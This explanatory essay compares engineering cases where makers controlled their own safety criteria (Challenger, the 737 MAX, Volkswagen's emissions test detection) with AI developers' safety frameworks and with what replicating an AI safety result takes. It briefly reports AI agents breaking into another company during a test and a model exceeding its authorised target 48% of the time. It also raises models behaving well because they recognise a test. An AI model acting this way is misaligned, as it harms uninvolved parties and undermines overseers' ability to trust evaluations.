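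### Challenger and the eroded seals

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints. The designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, but on several earlier flights the rings had eroded and let some gas past.

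Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, described in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* how NASA officials had come to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings. On one flight, a ring had eroded to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

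A safety factor is spare strength beyond the expected load. Feynman compared the rings to a new bridge that cracks under its normal load. If the crack goes only a third of the way through a beam, the bridge may stay up, but its design has failed and it has no safety factor. Nobody understood why the rings eroded more on some flights than on others, so nobody could rule out damage three times as deep on the next flight. NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but some of the measurements used to derive it were twice the predicted value.

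Officials also took comfort from the shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before Challenger's last mission. If every flight had carried a 1 in 100 risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 79%. A nearly perfect shuttle would have been only about 1.3 times as likely to produce the same record.

NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Louis Ullian, the launch range's safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might get the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that Ullian's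 rockets had carried no crew, and that the success rate of a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman found it unclear whether they meant that the rate was close to 1 or that it should be close to 1.

Estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight, varied just as widely.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines would make a mission fail |
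|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's own engineers at its Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The most independent estimate was also the most pessimistic, and it may have been too pessimistic. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions over the whole programme, neither because of the main engines. That rate, about 1 in 68, is close to the working engineers' estimate and far from the managers'.

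### A criterion that loosened in steps

Feynman found that NASA had also relaxed its rule for certifying the main engines. He traced the change for the turbine blades in one of the fuel pumps:

1. NASA began with a practice of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft. An engine could run for a given time only if two sample engines had run for twice as long without failing. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure.
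2. NASA kept replacing major parts, so it began to apply the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines.
3. Inspectors found cracks in one set of blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, without halving it. It defended this by citing a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, since half of that is 1,900. Two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.
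4. NASA then counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. By that definition, no engine had ever failed.

Feynman accepted that the last step might be reasonable, because inspectors could replace a cracked blade before it broke. The FAA was considering a rule that allowed for the time a crack takes to grow. But it would apply the rule only to thoroughly tested materials with reliable models of crack growth, and the shuttle's engines met neither condition. A maker can have good reasons to relax a criterion, but NASA could relax its own before it had evidence to justify the change, which the FAA would not have allowed.

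The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each time the O-rings came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and reported their reasons to the formal review before the next flight. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next case. In Vaughan's account, nobody had to break a rule, because the rules let the same organisation decide which risks were acceptable. Feynman thought NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". But he too found that NASA had kept records of its waivers and its arguments for accepting each risk, which fits Vaughan's account better than it fits concealment.

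An outside body with authority over the criterion could have kept treating any erosion as a failure and grounded the shuttle until someone explained it. Repeating the test would probably have done harm, because the closest thing to a rerun was another flight, which would most likely have returned safely and made officials more confident. Ullian's count of failures among other rockets was a better check because it didn't depend on the shuttle's short record, but nothing obliged NASA to act on it.

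### How Boeing's staff came to approve the 737 MAX

NASA was judging its own vehicle, but airliners have an outside regulator, the FAA, which certifies them. The FAA has long allowed qualified people at the manufacturers to make some of the decisions on its behalf. At Boeing, these people belonged to a unit of about 1,500, whose members could approve part of a design for the FAA if they found that it met the agency's rules. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and also had to make the decisions the FAA had kept for itself.

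The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA then commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, made up of an outside chairman and 28 officials from the agency, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces many of the problems to software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System).

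The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes a sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

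Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how Boeing had rated this danger. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) and the international review together show how an assumption about pilots determined the safety standard that MCAS had to meet:

1. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before responding to a fault, often for one second to recognise it and three more to react.
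2. Boeing's design assumed that an airline pilot would respond correctly within the same four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have moved only a little over one degree by then, which a pilot could easily overcome.
3. Since pilots would correct the fault in time, Boeing rated it as a "major" hazard in normal flight. The two more serious ratings are "hazardous" and "catastrophic".
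4. Boeing then had to show only that the systems behind MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. The FAA doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have made it very hard to justify relying on one sensor.

Boeing checked its rating by having pilots fly a simulator in which the stabilizer moved as MCAS would move it, but it didn't simulate the false sensor reading that could set MCAS off. On the flights that crashed, that false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Those pilots had to diagnose several problems at once, not just the one Boeing had simulated.

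On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first moved the stabilizer for nine seconds, or about 2.4 degrees at the usual rate. The captain began to counter the movement about 12 seconds after it started, and only partly reversed it. Boeing had concluded that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would rebalance the aircraft each time.

The international panel found no studies that supported the four-second figure. The three-second part dates to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and how to respond. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to events they expected.

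### Who could have caught the assumption

The four-second figure for pilot reaction time came from FAA guidance, so part of the problem was a criterion set outside Boeing. But Boeing decided how to rate the hazard, what to leave out of the simulator, and what the FAA's engineers saw and when.

The FAA's engineers saw little of MCAS. The international review found that Boeing had scattered its description of the software across many documents and delivered the key safety analysis too late for the FAA to influence the design. Boeing originally intended MCAS to work only at high speeds, but extended it to low speeds during flight testing. The NTSB records that Boeing's pilots re-examined the hazard in a simulator after this change and kept the same rating. However, the international review found no documented safety analysis of the later versions, including the one the FAA certified.

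The FAA originally reserved approval of the MCAS safety documents for its own staff but later delegated it to Boeing's unit. The panel also found signs that Boeing employees acting for the FAA were under undue pressure. Boeing's procedures required them to try to resolve difficulties inside the company before involving FAA experts. The panel believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That judgement is informed but can't be tested, and FAA engineers might still have accepted the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, because the FAA's own guidance suggested that figure.

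An exact rerun of Boeing's simulator test would have left out the same alerts. An independent replication could have tested the assumption the rating depended on by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator, feeding it a false sensor reading, and timing their responses without telling them what to expect.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, was much harsher than the international review. It blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that had become too close to the company. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the report's other main factors. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested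 that the MAX complied with the rules. The committee replied that the rules needed repair if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months.

The international panel also concluded that compliance doesn't guarantee safety, but it said that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. Congress took a similar view in December 2020, when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but requires the FAA itself to check assumptions about human behaviour before delegating approvals for critical systems on airliners. The FAA must also approve the people who serve in a manufacturer's unit, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face fines.

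### Volkswagen and a test that everyone knew

Volkswagen could not relax a criterion, as NASA could, or approve its own designs, as Boeing could. US law limited how much nitrogen oxide, a common air pollutant, a diesel car could emit, and officials published the test procedure. The car ran through a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. But Volkswagen wrote the software that controlled its engines, and that software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The emission controls worked fully only when the software detected a test.

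The cheating came to light through a small research project. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, wanted on-road measurements of European diesels sold in the United States. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), from West Virginia University, recalled that representatives of Horiba, which makes measuring instruments, first approached them in November 2012. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000.

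The researchers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over set routes in California, as ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through laboratory tests at the California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator. Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported the results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*.

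On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road too. This made it unlikely that the portable instruments were reading too high and showed that a diesel could meet the limit in everyday driving.

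Hills and hard acceleration can also raise emissions, so these results did not prove that Volkswagen was cheating. ICCT (2014) combined the American measurements with European ones, covering 15 cars and 97 trips in total. Most of the European data came from members of a group that was already helping the European Commission add road tests to its rules. Commission officials evidently knew that laboratory tests were not enough, so a gap between laboratory and road emissions was not scandalous in itself.

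Regulators obtained the explanation using powers that the researchers lacked. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but the California regulator tested them again and found the problem remained. The company admitted what it had done in September 2015, after officials refused to approve its 2016 diesels. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university team, said that "serendipity" had played a major role and credited the California regulator with continuing the work.

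The law set the criterion for Volkswagen's cars, but that independence didn't prevent the problem, and a faithful rerun of the official test would have produced another pass. Outside researchers found the problem by testing the same claim in conditions the software didn't detect as a test. They didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone could get the cars and they had their own instruments. AI models that behave differently when tested raise a similar concern.

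### Why three failures can't give a failure rate

Challenger, the 737 MAX and the Volkswagen diesels are well known because something went wrong. They show how a maker's control can produce a false assurance of safety, but not how often it does. Suppose makers certify 1,000 products themselves, outsiders certify another 1,000, and ten in each group turn out to be dangerous. A writer who studied only the ten self-certified failures might find a conflict of interest behind every one, even though the two methods were equally safe. To compare the methods, the writer would need to count the failures and successes in each group.

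Aviation is the strongest counterexample to these cases. In a letter sent seven months after the Ethiopian crash, the chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. This record covers millions of flights, so it is much stronger evidence than the shuttle's 24 flights. The chairman credited the FAA's certification process with a major part in it, and the review noted that most aviation authorities also delegate approvals to industry.

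Aviation's safety record is not proof that delegating certification to manufacturers makes flying safer than full government certification would. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve much of the credit, and delegation is so common that there is no good comparison group. Delegation in aviation also comes with strong outside checks. Independent investigators examine crashes and publish their findings, and regulators can ground a whole fleet, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash. A developer that certified its own product without any of these checks couldn't cite aviation's record as evidence that the product is safe.

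Failures can also go undetected. An airliner crash is almost impossible to hide, so a long record without one is strong evidence of safety. Volkswagen's cars passed their official tests for years while exceeding the legal emissions limit on the road, and this might have continued if nobody had paid for road tests. Their apparently clean record before 2014 was therefore weak evidence that they met the limit.

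## Who sets the pass criteria at AI developers

AI developers write most of the limits that determine when a model needs stronger protection. This makes their position more like NASA's than that of Volkswagen, which cheated on a limit it had no power to change. Developers publish these limits in their safety frameworks, along with rules on who decides whether a model has crossed one. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nearly all of these people work for the developer or sit on its board.

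### Who decides at each company

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, staff experts assess the dangers and draft a risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then usually make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

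Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, and top management accepts or rejects the recommendation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the capability thresholds | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the trust | OpenAI |
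| Who judges whether a model has crossed one | Staff experts draft the assessment; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it | OpenAI's staff and the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can overrule that judgement | The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose; otherwise they learn of the decision afterwards | Top management can reject the group's advice; a board committee oversees the decision |
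| Who can change the policy | The board, in consultation with the trust | OpenAI |
| Whether outside testing is required | Testing is optional; outside review of a risk report is required in some cases | Optional |

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had a similar structure. The company defined its own thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, ran its own tests for them, and had internal governance bodies decide whether its response was adequate. The framework allowed the company to involve outsiders but did not require it.

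Whether Anthropic must get an outside review depends on its own conclusions about its models. A review is required when a risk report both covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research and, in its public version, omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. If Anthropic concludes that no model has crossed the threshold, it needs a review only if the trust asks for one. The trust must also approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company.

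Anthropic's employees are a further check. At least 200 of them must receive the unredacted report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. They can object to a decision but can't block it.

OpenAI's arrangements are harder to determine, partly because they are changing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves unclear when a review is compulsory. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

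### Rules that developers changed themselves

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained several precise testing rules. A year later the company reviewed its own compliance and published four shortcomings. One round of tests finished three days late. Staff had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating it. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, the tests couldn't establish the safety margin the policy called for, equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective computing power.

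Anthropic judged that none of this had caused more than minimal risk, and it relaxed several of the rules. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. It dropped the sixfold margin because the science was too immature to support a precise figure. It also stopped naming its tests in advance and began asking staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's reason was that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold required.

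These reasons are sensible, but NASA also had a sensible reason for tolerating cracked turbine blades. Anthropic published its lapses and its reasons, which let outsiders judge the changes. But if a company doesn't name a test in advance, it can choose the test after seeing results.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

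Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The standard covers protection against the theft of models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (employees working for a capable foreign government) from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

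Anthropic said the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than from theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing the model. For models that might automate AI research, it was worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't depend on theft. The argument is reasonable on its own terms. But a company might change a standard just before a model has to meet it either because the standard is badly designed or because the company can't meet it in time. It could publish the same explanation in both cases.

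### The end of the pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's central public commitment was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing development if Anthropic could not put the right safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

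The rewrite of 24 February dropped that promise. Anthropic now publishes two lists of measures for each threshold. The first covers measures it plans to take whatever other developers do, and the second, longer list covers measures it thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep the risk low. Anthropic does not commit to following the second list if other developers do not.

Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies paused while careless ones carried on, it said, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also hoped its policy would encourage industry standards and laws, but said that only some of those hopes had come true, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic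 revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

Anthropic retains two commitments to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model has contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither commitment applies in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

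The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but argued that the company had broken promises people relied on, which would make future agreements between companies and governments harder. In a follow-up post, thezvi called the new document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic could change it at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite inside Anthropic, argued that the mistake had been making such specific commitments.

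Whether Anthropic was right to change its policy depends largely on whether pausing alone would make the world safer, which is open to disagreement. The effect on the pass criterion is clearer. A model failed under the old policy if its risk was too high, but the consequence of a high risk now depends on what competitors are doing. Anthropic must estimate that without access to their internal evidence.

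### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The most consequential threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. If models help build better models, which then help even more, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can assess them. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation.

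Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a case in which "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it ever observed over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

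Doubling each researcher's output may not double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on other things. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A company progressing at double the rate would make two years of gains in one year, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The definition leaves much to Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic has to choose a measure of "aggregate capabilities", estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, and decide what counts as a plausible and substantial contribution from automation. Small differences in these judgements can change the result. Suppose a capability index rises by 30 points in a year. If Anthropic estimates that the index would have risen by 14 points without AI, progress has more than doubled. If the estimate is 16 points, progress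 has increased by a factor of about 1.9, which is below the threshold. Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI, so outsiders can dispute Anthropic's estimate but can't check it by measurement.

On 10 February 2026, when an earlier version of the threshold applied, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that establishing that a model had not crossed it required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

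The wording then changed three times in five months:

1. The February rewrite spoke of compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
2. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities and not the productivity of researchers, after readers pointed out that the text could mean either.
3. In July, it ruled out a case in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it down by as much, so that the overall pace stays level or falls. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wanted the threshold to detect the start of runaway improvement.

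The July change removed one way of meeting the threshold and took effect a week before the mid-July date covered by the company's next risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the change near the beginning. The report concludes that Anthropic had not reached a doubling, but METR considered it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company had already crossed the threshold.

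Anthropic reversed its position on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market flotation. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes the company as saying it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the company had published a system card stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the company's whole research programme.

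A company has good reason to count expectations, because benchmark results appear only after researchers have finished the work that produced the improvement. If it waited for those results, it would recognise the acceleration late, and Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that this had already happened. But a verdict based on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check, and Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't name the future models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

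Meeting the threshold triggers the requirement for outside review and calls for a list of planned measures, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Anthropic must delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors applies. Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report.

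### How twelve frameworks scored

The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI raise the question of how much these frameworks commit a company to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure this for the twelve companies that had published one. The researchers all worked for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on how it identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the decisions. They published the supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute a particular judgement.

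Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

That imaginary company would have scored lowest on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers the pass criteria, with 39% compared with 75% for governance. The real companies' median score was 17% for analysis and evaluation and 16% for identifying risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Only four of the twelve companies, not including OpenAI or Google DeepMind, described a senior risk officer or a similar role. Seven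 scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measured their own risk relative to their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry as each company cites the others' risk to justify its own. Some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A company with careful practices but a vague document would score badly. The scores also depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

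Anthropic's newer policy answers some of the study's criticisms. It explains each change in a log, requires the company to disclose every redaction in a public risk report, and commits it to an outside check about once a year. That check covers whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether its verdict was right. Anthropic also states that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its governance has probably improved since the study, but its pass criteria are no easier to check.

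The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals, is a more promising change. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws. It said how it would judge success and set a deadline of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording next to the company's announcement that it met the goal on 6 October. Anthropic graded itself, but readers can at least check whether it changed the goal. Readers of Study 329 could not make that check until outsiders obtained the protocol.

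OpenAI's written position has changed less. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, but it kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* too.

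### When the developer's own criterion counted against it

AI developers do not always bend their criteria to suit themselves, as an inconvenient result that OpenAI reported in 2026 shows. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, after more tests, that it did. OpenAI had never given a model that rating before.

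The rating changed the conditions of GPT-6 Astra's release but did not prevent it. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and requires them during development as well for a model rated Critical. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

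On 30 November, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. It introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He described the six-week delay as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger.

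These decisions show that a criterion a company sets for itself can constrain it. They are also credible evidence about the models, because a company has little to gain from falsely reporting that its product is too dangerous to release. It has more to gain from overstating a capability rating, since "Critical" also signals a highly capable model, which some customers want.

The failures that companies report are weak evidence that their passes can be trusted. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, even a developer that designs its test purely to win acceptance fails most unsafe systems. An outsider would therefore expect a few genuine failures from both a scrupulous developer and a strategic one. Someone would have to examine the models that passed to tell the two developers apart.

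Outside pressure may also have mattered more than the written criteria. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI was under close scrutiny for months afterwards. Its statements about GPT-6.1 Astra refer to safety standards in general and don't name a published threshold that the model crossed. OpenAI was willing to act on a bad internal result, which is valuable, but other managers could have weighed the same result differently without breaking a rule. Similarly, Anthropic's policy allowed its delay but did not clearly require it.

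Both companies now want common rules, partly because a developer that holds back can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. In late November, OpenAI proposed shared capability limits, with extra safeguards for models about to exceed them. It suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI published its own models' scores to help start a common standard, but it calculated them on its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

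## What it takes to replicate an AI safety result

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model, reports an encouraging safety result. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

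An outsider would need seven things to check this result. The table lists each one with an explanation of the fall from 48% to 0% that the outsider couldn't rule out without it. These explanations are hypothetical, not findings about Astra.

| What the outsider needs | What might otherwise explain the fall |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, with safeguards on or off | Astra had its safeguards on and Sol did not |
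| The test items, or an equivalent private set | Astra had trained on similar tasks |
| The harness and its settings | Astra's tools gave it fewer ways to reach other targets |
| The elicitation effort and computing budget | Astra ran out of budget before it strayed |
| The scoring rule | The grader missed some kinds of trespass |
| Raw transcripts, including the reasoning | Astra recognised the test and behaved well for that reason |
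| The number of runs and their spread | There were few runs; zero cases in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% |

A rerun has to match the original on all seven. An independent replication can use its own test items, harness and scoring, but whoever runs it still needs to know what the developer used in order to explain any difference between the two results.

### The exact model and the test items

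Developers sometimes use one name for several versions of a model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the confusion this caused over Claude Mythos Preview. Sceptics said Anthropic had exaggerated the model's hacking ability, citing a range of tests on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well. Some of those tests used an early internal version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. On an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, it was about seven months ahead of the trend, compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5.

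Safeguards can hide a model's ability, but removing them doesn't always raise its score. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removes refusals can also damage a model's ability.

The tested version of a model also has to stay available, because developers replace models every few months and outsiders can't repeat a test on a model that has been withdrawn. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for stable access that continues after an update. A developer could also submit one version for testing and release another. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests giving each version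 an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. Someone would still have to verify that the identifier belonged to the model in use.

Outsiders who can't see any test items may not know what a score measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but no sample question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that a reader couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

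Publishing the whole set of questions could put them in the training data of later models, and a high score might then reflect memorized answers. An outsider can avoid this by writing new questions that test the same skills, but needs to see a few of the originals to judge whether the new ones are as hard.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI model must work out without instructions. It shows unusually clearly how much a harness can affect a model's score, though it is not a safety test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports Astra's scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's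 hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

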